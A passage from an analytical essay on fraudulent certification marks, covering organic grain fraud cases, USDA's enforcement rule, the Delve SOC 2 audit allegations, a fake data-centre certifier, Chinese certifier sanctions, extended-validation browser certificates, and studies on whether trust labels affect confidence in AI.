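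In Cihon and colleagues' terms, the way a farmer grew the grain is a "Potemkin attribute", meaning that testing the finished product can't verify it. Whether Pellworth tested Screener properly is another. Bias is more like a pesticide residue, which testing can detect.

In the American organic scheme, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) writes the rules and accredits certifiers, who inspect farms and issue certificates.

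### Randy Constant's fields

Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, owned a company with genuine USDA certificates to grow organic corn and soybeans in Missouri and Nebraska, according to Feed Strategy's *Sentences handed down to 4 in US organic fraud scheme*. He sold grain through his Iowa brokerage, Jericho Solutions, and from 2010 to 2017 he told customers that it came from his certified fields. The Justice Department's *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* reports that he had bought some of the grain from other growers, some came from certified fields sprayed with unauthorised chemicals, and some was a mixture of organic and ordinary grain.

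Constant sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain for at least $142 million, and falsely marketed over 90% of it as organic. In 2016 his sales equalled about 7% of the comparable organic corn grown in the United States and 8% of the organic soybeans. Most of the grain fed chickens and cattle, so farmers who believed his claims then sold falsely labelled meat.

He didn't need to forge a certificate because his farming company had a valid one that customers could look up. That certificate covered his fields, not the grain in a particular truck. Using it to sell other grain made it a transferred mark, and other farmers have done the same with their certificates. James Wolf, a certified organic farmer in Minnesota, bought ordinary grain and resold it as organic between 2013 and 2021. He gave buyers copies of his own certificate, according to DTN's *Wolf Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison* (2023).

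Competitors exposed Constant by telling federal investigators that his prices were too low for organic crops, The Counter reports. Mark Kastel, whose watchdog group, the Cornucopia Institute, helped the investigators, said the investigation would never have happened otherwise. The competitors were losing sales to Constant, which gave them a reason to speak up that his customers lacked.

In August 2019 a federal judge sentenced Constant to 122 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $120 million. Constant died before he was due to report to prison. Three Nebraska farmers who had supplied him got 3, 20 and 24 months. A Missouri grower, John Burton, later got nearly two years, according to the Justice Department.

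### Adding up the harvest

A certifier can catch this kind of fraud with a mass-balance check, which compares what a farm sold with what its certified land could have produced. Suppose, for illustration, that Constant had 3,000 certified acres, all planted with corn, and that organic corn yields 120 bushels an acre. A bushel of corn weighs about 25.4 kilograms, so the harvest would be

3,000 × 120 = 360,000 bushels, or about 9,100 tonnes a year.

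His real sales averaged about 1.5 million bushels a year, or about 38,000 tonnes if it had all been corn. That is four times the imagined harvest and would have required about 12,500 acres. Even at 200 bushels an acre, a good yield for a farmer who uses synthetic fertiliser, 3,000 acres would produce only about 15,000 tonnes, so the inspector could notice the gap without knowing the precise yield.

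The result doesn't depend much on the invented acreage either. In a later defendant's case, the Justice Department (2020) said grain bought from other farmers made up the significant majority of the roughly $140 million loss, so Constant must have sold more than twice what his own fields grew.

His customers couldn't easily have noticed that the total was impossible, because they would have needed to see all his invoices. He had ten customers, according to AgWeb's *‘Mastermind’ Charged with Fraud for Marketing Non-Organic Grain*. If they had bought equal shares, each would have received about 3,800 tonnes a year, well within what 3,000 acres could produce.

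The check is much weaker against small frauds. A farm with 1,000 certified acres of soybeans that harvests 35 bushels an acre but reports 40 can buy 5,000 bushels of ordinary soybeans and sell them as organic without arousing suspicion. DTN's *Organic Import Fraud* (2017) gives prices of $8.68 a bushel for ordinary soybeans and $17 to $18 for organic, so the farm would make about $45,000 extra a year.

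A mass-balance check also can't detect a farmer who breaks the rules on certified land. The Nebraska farmers admitted putting pesticides and nitrogen on some certified fields, according to Tovar's *Nebraska Farmers Plead Guilty to Fraudulently Marketing Organic Grain*. The certified acres existed and the yields were plausible, so the numbers for those fields would have matched.

### The soybeans that came through Turkey

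While Constant was still selling his grain, much larger cargoes were arriving by sea. DTN reports that imports of organic corn from Turkey grew from 15,000 tonnes in 2014 to 399,000 in 2016, and soybeans from 14,000 to 165,000. In a presentation on the grain trade, Golbitz applied the idea of mass balance to whole countries, asking whether they were exporting more organic grain than they grew.

John Bobbe, who ran an organic farmers' cooperative, gave USDA the names of suspicious ships in September 2016. He says officials told him it was too late to investigate, according to Modern Farmer's *Dirty Feed, Done Dirt Cheap* (2018). The Washington Post then traced three shipments and published its findings in May 2017. One was 46 million pounds of corn (about 21,000 tonnes) from a Romanian company that had no organic certificate, according to Organic-Market.info's *Fraud cases in the US*.

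USDA's *Revocation of Certification* (2017), a letter to the Turkish grain handler Beyaz Agro, describes how another cargo came to be certified organic. Hakan Organics, a related company in Dubai, had imported soybeans from Ukraine into Turkey. Exporters had fumigated them with aluminium phosphide, which organic rules forbid. Beyaz Agro asked an accredited certifier, Kiwa-BCS, for transaction certificates, which state that a particular load is organic. It submitted shipping papers for 16,250 tonnes and another accredited certifier's certificates for about 26,244 tonnes of organic soybeans from Russia, but left out the documents that named Ukraine. Kiwa-BCS issued three certificates, and the soybeans went to California.

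A mass-balance check of those papers would have found nothing wrong, because the papers showed nearly 10,000 tonnes more organic soybeans than the ship was carrying. Looking up the certificates or testing a digital signature wouldn't have helped either, because a real certifier had issued them based on false information.

USDA exposed the fraud by comparing documents from different sources. The American importer had invoices for "non-GMO" soybeans (not genetically modified), while the versions sent to Kiwa-BCS said "organic". Ukrainian officials had recorded the fumigation on four plant-health certificates, and a Turkish certificate for the combined load listed all four certificate numbers. Both countries' authorities confirmed the records. These officials were checking for pests and gained nothing from the organic price, so their documents were better evidence than anything the seller had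 supplied.

Beyaz Agro's chief executive admitted in May 2017 that the soybeans were not organic, and USDA revoked the company's certification on 1 June. Hakan Organics blamed Beyaz Agro and appealed. USDA's *Administrator's Decision* rejected the appeal, partly because Beyaz Agro's chief executive had signed a sales contract as Hakan's general coordinator. Revocation carries a five-year ban from certification.

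Prosecutors unsealed criminal charges against both Hakan companies and three people in January 2023, alleging a wider scheme from 2015 to 2017, according to the Justice Department's *Multinational Corporation and Several Individuals Charged with Multimillion-Dollar Organic Grain Fraud Scheme*. The defendants are presumed innocent, and the department's case page, last updated in April 2024, lists no outcome.

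### What the new rule requires

USDA published its Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule in January 2023 and fully implemented it on 19 March 2024. Importers now need organic certification, as do many brokers and traders who used to work without it. A brokerage like Jericho Solutions would normally need its own certificate and an annual inspection.

Every organic shipment entering the United States needs an electronic import certificate that gives its origin, quantity and product type. The certificates go into a USDA database, and officials compare them with customs records. Officials also look for unusually large shipments and for countries that don't normally export organic products, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Organic Insider* (2026), which reprints a USDA bulletin. Turkey's corn exports in 2016 would have stood out in both checks.

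At each annual visit, inspectors must do a mass-balance check (Federal Register, 2023) and a trace-back audit, which follows products through the records to their source. For businesses at high risk of fraud, the audits extend along the supply chain. Certifiers must also make unannounced inspections of at least 5% of the operations they certify. If they chose 5% at random each year, a farm would have about a 30% chance of at least one surprise visit in seven years (1 − 0.95⁷). Certifiers can improve on random selection by visiting suspicious farms first.

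The rule might not have stopped the Ukrainian soybeans. A certifier misled by the same false papers could have issued a valid import certificate that matched the customs record. A trace-back audit might have caught the fraud if the auditor had contacted the supposed Russian suppliers instead of relying on the exporter's file.

### Has the rule worked?

USDA's *Organic Insider* reports that officials at the port of Long Beach recently tested pea protein because they considered it high-risk. One shipment carried the USDA Organic seal but had neither a certified importer nor a valid import certificate, and another tested positive for a prohibited substance. Officials refused entry to both, more than 21 tons in all, and USDA had the exporter's organic certification suspended.

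In 2025, irregular data also led investigators to two companies that had imported Chinese products without import certificates. One couldn't show that its plant extracts and juices were organic, according to USDA's *Organic Insider*, and its supplier temporarily lost its certification. These cases show that a missing database entry can start an investigation, whereas in 2017 USDA needed tips and a newspaper story.

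*National Organic Program (NOP) Update for the National Organic Standards Board (NOSB)* (Tucker, 2026) reports 302,599 electronic import certificates between March 2024 and December 2025. In 2025, 95% of certificates matched customs filings. At 3,500 certificates a week, the other 5% would be about 175 a week, but some of those are probably clerical errors, which makes the overall figures harder to interpret. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *New HTS Code Flagging and Filing Reminders* describes filers who enter other data where the certificate's details should go. Since February 2026, the customs system has rejected entries under more organic product codes if the filing is missing.

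Officials diverted about 12,000 tonnes from the organic trade to the ordinary market in 2025, less than the single cargo of Ukrainian soybeans. In the first half of 2026 they diverted only 62 tonnes, though they blocked another 417 tonnes worth $8.3 million. The drop in diversions could mean that there were fewer false cargoes or that officials found fewer. Because USDA targets shipments it already suspects, its results don't show how common fraud is. Tests on a random sample would give a better estimate.

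Staffing could limit the rule's effect. Tucker, who runs the organic programme, lists overextended certifiers and problems with mass-balance checks among its challenges. The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Washington Developments Affecting Organic Agriculture* gives an industry estimate that about a third of USDA's staff have left. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 addresses another weakness. Its supporters say imported feed can still enter on foreign certificates without routine residue tests, according to Ripon Advance's *Nunn cosponsors bipartisan bill to ensure foreign organic food labels meet U.S* (2026).

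### When does fraud pay?

For someone who cares only about money, fraud pays when

G > C + p × F,

where G is the gain, C is the cost of carrying out the fraud, p is the probability of detection and F is the penalty, including any gain that the authorities take back.

The Washington Post estimated that the label added about $4 million to the value of the soybeans that went to California, according to *Imported 'Organic' Grain Shipments Treated With Pesticides* (2017). Suppose one trader got all of it and spent $100,000 on false papers and other costs. To make the fraud unprofitable on average, the penalty would have to exceed $3.9 million divided by the probability of being penalized.

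| Probability of detection | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $3.9 million |
| 50% | $7.8 million |
| 20% | $19.5 million |
| 10% | $39 million |
| 5% | $78 million |

Doubling the probability of detection halves the penalty needed to deter fraud. Fines can make up for poor detection only up to a point, because a company can't pay more than it has. If the trader has only $5 million, a fine that takes all of it won't deter the fraud unless the probability of detection is at least 78%.

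With F at $4 million, taking back the gain leaves the fraud profitable unless the chance of detection is at least 97.5%. USDA warned Beyaz Agro of a civil penalty of $11,000 per violation if it kept selling organic products. Three such penalties on top of the lost gain would lower that threshold only to about 97%. Diverting a cargo to the ordinary market is no harsher than taking back the gain, because the owner still gets the ordinary price.

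A five-year ban is a stronger deterrent for a trader who also has honest organic business to lose. If that business earns $1 million a year, the ban raises F to about $9 million, and a 43% chance of detection is enough to deter fraud. But a ban does little to deter someone who can get certified under another name. Feed Strategy describes a South Dakota man who used his sister-in-law and a college friend as "figurehead executives" to obtain organic certificates.

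Prison is hard to value in dollars, but the formula gives the value it would need to have to deter fraud. The Justice Department put Wolf's profits at $19.6 million. He agreed to forfeit all of it and got three years in prison. If he had expected a 50% chance of detection, the prison term would have had to seem as bad as losing another $19.6 million, or about $6.5 million per year. At a 90% chance, about $700,000 per year would have been enough.

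Before 2017, fraudulently labelled grain imports probably had very little chance of being detected. USDA had issued no sanctions for fraudulent grain labelling in recent years, even as imports of organic corn and soybeans tripled. In fiscal year 2025 it levied more than $845,000 in civil penalties for all organic violations, about a fifth of the estimated gain from one cargo. AI vendors that use false marks could have a similarly low chance of being caught. If Pellworth had a 10% chance of being caught with a false CE marking, the maximum fine of €600,000 would have an expected cost of only €60,000, which a single hospital contract might cover.

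## What happens when the certifier is fake or does no real audit?

A trader misled a real certifier into approving the Ukrainian soybeans. A vendor doesn't need to deceive a certifier if it invents one or pays one that approves without an audit. The biggest recent scandal of this kind involves AI companies and SOC 2, the accountants' report on data protection.

### What a SOC 2 report contains

The AICPA sets the rules for SOC 2 reports, and only a licensed accounting firm may sign one. Vendors often wrongly call the report a certificate. It opens with the auditor's opinion, followed by a statement from the company's managers vouching for the contents. The company then describes its systems and lists its safeguards, known as controls, such as deleting a customer's data when the customer leaves. For each control, the auditor records a test and its result.

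The company writes the description and usually the list of controls, but the tests, results and opinion must be the auditor's own work. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Every report covers security, and a company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

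No law requires a SOC 2 report, but large customers often do. Scytale, which sells compliance software, rented billboards and an LED truck during New York's tech week in June 2026 to tell start-ups they were losing deals without one, according to Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*. That was advertising, but Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, also describes the report as the standard sign of trust in business software. If Pellworth had one, the hospital could learn whether Pellworth restricts which employees can open nurses' applications, but nothing about how Screener ranks them.

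### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a San Francisco start-up valued at $300 million, sold software that it said could get companies through such audits in days. In March 2026 an anonymous customer, working with users at other client companies, accused it of faking the process. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) writes that the customer's company could publish a "trust page", a public list of its security measures, as soon as it logged in. The page listed a penetration test (a simulated attack by hired experts) and a data recovery exercise, neither of which took place, and the list did not change after the audit.

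The software also supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that nobody had held, three security incidents and a risk assessment with ten standard risks. Customers only had to click to accept this evidence. The system also showed training, laptop checks and background checks as complete for some employees who had done nothing.

DeepDelver has a grievance, since DeepDelver's company lost sales when stricter customers asked for proof. But DeepDelver also admits that the company knowingly sent customers false policies and kept quiet. Few people would invent such an embarrassing admission, although an anonymous writer risks less by confessing.

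The leaked documents are better evidence than the memoir. In December 2025 someone emailed several hundred Delve clients to say that the company had left a spreadsheet of draft audit reports open to the public. The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and DeepDelver found the same stock sentence about security software in 493 of them. The exception was Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company, which had written its own description, but its tests and results still matched those in the other reports.

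Identical descriptions could simply mean that customers used the same template. The test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor couldn't test four controls because the relevant event hadn't happened. For example, no client had lost a customer during the period. Some of the files are duplicates or trial runs, so suppose that only 200 were for separate, real companies, and that each had a 90% chance of keeping all its customers. The chance that all 200 did so would be

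0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000007,

or less than one in a billion. At 99% each, it would be about 13%, but the reports also stated that none of the companies had made significant changes to key staff, which is unusual for a start-up.

Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion before the client had described its own systems. One trial entry named the company "g", and the spreadsheet produced an auditor's report for it.

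DeepDelver says that more than 99% of Delve's clients in the previous six months had used one of two audit firms, Accorp for SOC 2 or Gradient for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Delve had described its auditors as American, but DeepDelver traced both firms to India and found that they had little more than postal addresses in the United States. An Indian firm can do a good audit, so the more serious allegation is that these firms signed whatever Delve had written. One draft had the cover of a third firm, Accorian, but Accorp's licence number.

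### Delve's reply and the lawsuit

Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors give the final opinions, that customers can choose their own auditors, and that the supposed fake evidence consists of standard templates.

Templates would explain the matching descriptions and lists of controls, but not why results appeared before a test could have taken place, unless the auditors replaced those results later. DeepDelver compared drafts with finished reports, including those of Ziina and Cluely, and found that the auditor had added only a digital signature.

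*Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (The Tech, 2026) reports that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, dropped the company. Inc. reports that several clients, including the AI coding company Lovable, announced they were moving to rivals. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve said it would continue and offered all its customers free new audits and penetration tests from April 2026.

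The allegations have also reached court. On 27 March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used program for connecting software to AI models. The compromised versions were online for about 40 minutes. Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, then confirmed a major data breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve.

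Two people affected by the breach filed an amended class action in a Texas federal court on 5 April against Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's maker, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. They allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports, a figure that apparently counts every SOC 2 file in the leak. They will have to show that the alleged fabrication contributed to their loss. Mercor was not a Delve customer, and an honest audit might not have stopped attackers from stealing the password or key used to publish LiteLLM. After the breach, LiteLLM left Delve and said it would seek a new certification through a competitor. The plaintiffs treat this as an implicit admission that the old certification was inadequate, but it could equally be a response to the publicity.

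### The data centre that certified itself

Delve's clients had an outside firm's signature, but Deepak Jain, who ran the Maryland company AiNET, allegedly made up the certifier. From 2012 to 2018, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission paid his company about $10.7 million to use its data centre. Prosecutors said that Jain had created an entity called Uptime Council and drafted letters in which it rated the centre Tier IV, the highest level for reliability and security (U.S. Department of Justice, *Data Center Company CEO Indicted for Major Fraud and Making False Statements*). The name closely resembles that of the Uptime Institute, which IT Brew (2024) identifies as the real issuer of such ratings.

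NDTV's *Indian Origin Ex-CEO Pays $1.8 Million To Resolve Case Of False Claims* reports that the contract required only Tier III, but the government alleged that the centre didn't reach that either. During the contract, the SEC had trouble with the centre's security, cooling and power. Five years after the original letter, Jain allegedly had an employee send an updated one. The SEC could probably have exposed the Council at any time by asking which other data centres it had inspected.

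A grand jury indicted Jain in October 2024. Under a deferred prosecution agreement filed on 21 January 2026, he must pay the SEC $1 million in restitution and a $500,000 penalty, and do 150 hours of community service, according to SEC OIG's *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC* (2026). A defendant who keeps to the terms of such an agreement normally avoids a conviction. In August, AiNET and Jain also agreed to pay $1.8 million to settle a civil case, according to GRC Report. The payments total at most $3.3 million, about 31% of what the SEC paid for the data centre, and came more than a decade after the contract began.

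### Real certifiers that skipped the audit

On 18 September 2026, China's market regulator published six cases against certification bodies it had approved. Chinese state media reported them in *斩断虚假认证黑色产业链！市场监管总局公布6起典型案例* (李, 2026).

| Where authorities acted | What the certifier did | Gains confiscated (yuan) | Fine (yuan) | Effect on its approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Skipped required site visits, forged files, cut audit time | 4,180,900 | 311,000 | Withdrawn |
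| Shanghai | Kept certificates for power banks in force after factories fell short | 77,600 | 200,000 | Lost for power banks and lithium batteries |
| Shanxi | Cut audit days and did the first stage off site | 5,000 | 70,000 | No withdrawal announced |
| Henan | Certified services outside its approval, used unqualified auditors | 115,139 | 100,000 | No withdrawal announced |
| Jiangxi | Accepted a written promise in place of a missing test report | 2,100 | 70,000 | No withdrawal announced |
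| Guangdong | Left a site unvisited and forged the records | None announced | None announced | Withdrawn |

In the Guangdong case, the lead auditor left the audit before visiting a key site. During the investigation, the certifier changed records in the regulator's own database to invent a follow-up audit. A registry's reliability therefore depends on the controls over who can change its records.

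The Beijing fine was only 7% of the gains. Even counting the confiscated money, the penalty would deter someone who cares only about money only if the chance of being caught were above 93%. Withdrawing approval is a much heavier penalty for a firm that wants to stay in business, and it also protects buyers who hear about it.

Other certifiers claim an approval they don't have. The International Accreditation Service (IAS), an American accreditation body, publishes a list called *False Claims of Accreditation*, with more than 40 entries from December 2019 to March 2026. Many entries concern copying of the IAS logo, in one case by a gambling website. A Chinese certifier used another company's accreditation number. A Saudi certifier put the logo on a food safety certificate although its accreditation didn't cover that work. IAS cancelled a Californian calibration firm's accreditation in October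 2019 and found the mark still on the firm's website more than six years later.

The list also includes BQC Assessment, an Indian company that removed false claims of accreditation from its website by November 2025. DeepDelver says the person named as an auditor on Delve's platform had ties to BQC. If true, this would be a good reason to ask more questions about the audits, though it wouldn't show that anything was wrong with them.

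IAS can list only the misuse of its own name that it hears about. Buyers are therefore better off searching its directory of accredited bodies, where a missing name indicates that IAS has not accredited the certifier, than relying on a certifier's absence from the list of offenders.

### Why bad audits find customers

The company that pays for an audit usually wants a clean report quickly, but its customers and their users suffer if the report is wrong. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes this mismatch as the structural problem behind the Delve allegations. A strict auditor can lose the client to a lenient one, just as strict website seals lost members to TRUSTe. ISO certification and AIUC-1 also let the vendor pay its assessor, so the problem extends well beyond SOC 2.

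Customers could correct this by rejecting poor reports. DeepDelver's company found that quite a few large customers didn't read its report or trust page and only needed to tick a box. Others asked for the penetration test report and the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several deals because it couldn't produce honest ones. Careful customers can therefore lose a vendor some sales, but it can still profit if enough others are careless.

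Few readers could have discovered the copying, because vendors normally share SOC 2 reports in confidence, so each customer sees one report and has nothing to compare it with. Outsiders found Symantec's errors in public logs, but DeepDelver needed a leak to find the copying.

AI can make false evidence easier to produce, though the Delve case is a poor example because, according to DeepDelver, the product contained hardly any AI and relied on templates. A forger with a current language model could write different board minutes, risk assessments and test results for every client in good English, without the missing words and repeated sentences that gave the Delve reports away. Investigators would then have to check whether the meetings and tests took place, for instance by interviewing the supposed attendees or getting records directly from the system that made them.

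### Could the auditor have done the work?

The number of hours in a year is harder to fake than a set of minutes. An honest firm can't issue more reports than its staff have time to prepare:

reports × minimum hours per report ≤ auditors × working hours per auditor.

Like the mass-balance check on grain, an audit check can compare the hours a firm's reports would require with the hours its auditors have. Suppose one firm prepared all 494 leaked reports in a year, and each auditor has 1,500 hours a year for client work. SOC 2 has no fixed minimum number of hours, but the accountants' old WebTrust seal, which is a reasonable guide, needed 50 to 100 hours for a first audit.

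| Minimum hours per report | Total hours | Full-time auditors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9,880 | 7 |
| 50 | 24,700 | 17 |
| 100 | 49,400 | 33 |

The firm would fail the check with five qualified people, even on the most generous assumption, but pass with forty. The check therefore depends on a reliable count of staff, which few audit firms publish, and an honest count of reports. It doesn't show that Accorp lacked the capacity.

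Prices allow a rougher version of the check. DeepDelver says Delve cut its price to $6,000 for a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the first two had cost nothing, that would leave $30 an hour for expert testers. DeepDelver's company received only an automated scan. A director of Gradient later offered to arrange both audits for less than $2,000, or under $20 an hour if each took 50 hours. Wages are lower in India than in the United States, so a low price alone doesn't prove that the work won't be done, but a buyer should ask how many hours it covers.

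Like mass balance, the check is best at catching large-scale fraud. A firm with 20 auditors could produce 600 reports a year at 50 hours each. If it did 400 properly, it could sign another 200 without reading them and still pass. Software that actually collects evidence from a client's systems also reduces the hours an honest audit takes, so a 50-hour minimum might penalize good firms that use it along with firms that skip the work.

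China's rules for quality-management audits set the audit time and list the acceptable reasons for shortening it. The certifier in the Shanxi case cut the time because its auditors were experienced and efficient, which wasn't a listed reason. Such rules make a breach easy to prove, but they don't ensure that auditors use their time well.

### Auditing the auditors

American accounting firms that do this kind of work already undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a sample of it. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file was often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If a firm's timelines look unreasonably short, reviewers may now compare several reports, often about five, with one another and with the previous year's. If the risk assessments, samples and tests are identical,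 reviewers will probably find that the work breaks professional standards. The firm may then have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to check completed audits.

From June, the AICPA also planned to contact review leaders before they chose which files to examine. Under a separate programme, an expert rechecks some of the reviewers' conclusions.

Comparing reports is a clear improvement, since nobody can spot a copy by looking at one document. If a firm copied all its reports, any two would reveal it. Suppose, though, that it copied only a fifth of them and the reviewer picked five at random. The reviewer would need to draw at least two copies to notice the match, and the chance of that is

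1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 26%.

If the firm had copied half its reports, the chance would be 81%. But these figures hold only if the copies look alike, and a firm could use AI to reword them. Reviewers would do better to pick a few tests and ask the client's staff whether the auditor ran them.

Chinese inspectors found four of the six cases through random checks of certifiers or their certificates. A random check can reach a firm that nobody has complained about. Its value depends on how often it happens and whether the inspectors have a stake in the result. Peer reviewers, for example, come from the same profession as the firms they review and may later be reviewed by those firms' partners.

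### Changing who chooses and who pays

A more direct remedy is to stop vendors from hiring their own auditors. Vendors would pay into a common fund, whose managers would assign each vendor an auditor at a fixed fee. An auditor who reported bad news would no longer lose the client.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in 2013. They assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under this system reported far fewer dirty plants as clean, and the plants cut their pollution. The economists changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much the pool would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a company's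 security over the past three months.

SOC 2 has no authority that could force vendors into a pool that assigns their auditors. A group of large customers could set one up by accepting only reports from auditors it had assigned, though this could slow sales and raise prices for small vendors. Whoever runs the pool must also want accurate reports. A platform that sells "passing" and steers vendors to auditors already centralises the choice of auditor, but it shares the vendors' interest in passing.

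Rotation, which requires a vendor to change auditors every few years, is simpler and probably weaker. It can end a cosy relationship, and a new auditor might notice old mistakes. But if the vendor picks the next auditor, it can pick another lenient one. DeepDelver says that Delve moved its ISO 27001 work to a different firm after the leak and calls the new firm no better. In the Shanxi case, the certifier justified keeping the first stage off site by claiming that the client's system was mature because it had moved from another certifier. A new auditor should have to repeat the full audit, because otherwise switching can reduce scrutiny.

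### Making auditors pay for mistakes

Liability would give auditors a reason to refuse bad work even when the client is paying, but courts have been inconsistent about imposing it, as the PIP cases showed. American cases about financial audits have also gone both ways. King & Spalding's *District of Delaware Magistrate Judge Recommends Dismissal of Securities Claim Against BDO* (2025) reports that a magistrate judge recommended dismissing investors' claim against BDO in February 2025. In August 2026, a California judge refused to dismiss investors' claim against KPMG in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re SVB Financial Group Securities Litigation* (2026). Neither case concerns SOC 2, and the KPMG ruling only lets the claim continue.

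Investors can often show how far a share price fell, but the hospital would have a harder time showing that it chose Screener because of an audit report and that a proper audit would have found the problem. The Texas complaint over LiteLLM names Delve but no audit firm.

A court can also award more than an auditor owns. If a firm with $200,000 signs 500 worthless reports at $1,000 each, it takes in $500,000, and its owners may have withdrawn most of that before anyone sues. Compulsory insurance would help because it would provide money for claims, and insurers would want to see how a firm works before covering it. An insurer could ask for the number of reports, the hours spent on each and the testers' names, and charge more or refuse cover if the figures were implausible.

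## Do buyers and AI agents check the marks they see?

A buyer who checks a mark can avoid the harm from a false one, while lawsuits and insurance claims come only after it has misled someone. Some of the best evidence on whether people check comes from web browsers, which for about twelve years showed a verified company name next to the addresses of some websites.

### The second Stripe, Inc

The names came from extended validation certificates, which date from 2007 and confirm a company's legal identity, according to The Register's *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome* (2019). Browsers displayed the company's name so that visitors to a fake bank site would notice the bank's name was missing. The PKI Consortium (2019), which argued for keeping the name visible, cites Bank of America, whose certificate identifies a Delaware corporation with registration number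 2927442.

Company names, however, aren't unique. In December 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll showed that he had registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky, although the well-known payment company of that name is incorporated in Delaware. He paid $100 for the registration and $77 for an extended validation certificate, and needed less than an hour, according to Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018). At the time, Safari showed the company's name in place of the web address (Willison, *12th December 2017*, 2017), so a fraudster wouldn't have needed a convincing address.

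Comodo, the issuer, had certified a real company under its correct name, so Carroll hadn't forged anything. It revoked the certificate in March 2018, then apologised and offered a new one. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018) explains that Carroll's site contained an essay about the problem and made no attempt to deceive, and that staff had no instructions for such a case. Rowley and Hollebeek, writing for the rival issuer DigiCert, describe an automatic check of each new request against certificates already issued, but concede that the procedure for settling name disputes was not well defined.

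AI certificates could have the same weakness. If Orlund's registry lists only company names, another company called Pellworth, registered in a different country, could claim the first one's entry as its own. The hospital would need to compare registration numbers as well as names.

### What happened when Chrome hid the name

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether users relied on the site owner's name shown in Chrome. For two weeks in January 2019, the researchers, who worked at Google, hid the name from a random 1% of Chrome users and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of users. To the first group, genuine sites looked like a perfect fake with only the name missing.

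For every 100 visits to pages with these certificates, users submitted 43.49 forms without the name and 43.45 with it. They were also about equally likely to accept Chrome's offer to fill in their credit card details. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in forms rules out a drop of more than 0.30 per 100 visits without the name, so at most about one submission in 145 depended on seeing it.

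Users who saw the name clicked to open the panel with details about the site on 0.25% of page loads, compared with 0.02% for users who didn't. They rarely did anything in the panel, so some of the clicks may have been accidental.

The experiment couldn't show whether some people typed a false password to be safe, or whether a missing name would have made them more suspicious of an odd web address. In a separate survey, Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC. Some saw a company name followed by the country code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. These people felt as comfortable logging in as everyone else, and at most 8% of any group mentioned the code. One participant wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

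Safari dropped the company name in 2018. Chrome and Firefox moved it out of the address bar in autumn 2019, so their users now have to click to find it. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, acknowledged that no single study proved the name useless, but judged that the research as a whole didn't justify displaying it so prominently. Some names were also confusing. Browsers showed "Intuit Inc." for the financial site Mint, and Hunt's *Extended Validation Certificates Are Really Really Dead* reports that they showed "Rapid Web Services" for a shop called The SSL Store.

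The PKI Consortium argued that the name tells users and the police whom to pursue if something goes wrong. This is a good reason to keep the name in the certificate, where investigators can find it, but it doesn't show that displaying the name protects people when they type a password. EU legislators nevertheless want browsers to recognise and display a similar identity certificate. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) examines the dispute over that rule, which security researchers and browser makers have criticised in open letters.

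Thompson and colleagues recommend full-page warnings instead of reassuring symbols. People can react to a warning without remembering what a safe page looks like. The equivalent for AI would be an alert that Screener's certificate has been revoked, which the hospital would be more likely to notice than a missing badge.

### Do labels make people trust AI?

A hospital choosing software has more time than someone logging in to a bank, so it might look at a mark more carefully. Researchers have tested how labels affect trust in AI, but mostly with members of the public.

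*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the population by age and gender. Each person picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as hiring, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, the Swiss scheme mentioned earlier, and rated the same systems again, this time assuming they had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones.

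The survey had no control group that gave two ratings without hearing about a label. Some participants may have raised their second rating because they guessed what the researchers expected. The label also meant less to people than the ratings suggest. In interviews with 12 other people, 11 said the label's security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two said the same about "fair user interaction", the criterion that matters most for Screener.

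Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust*, found that seals generally didn't change trust in AI systems, but trust rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. If this pattern holds, a forger would gain most by copying the mark of the issuer people trust most.

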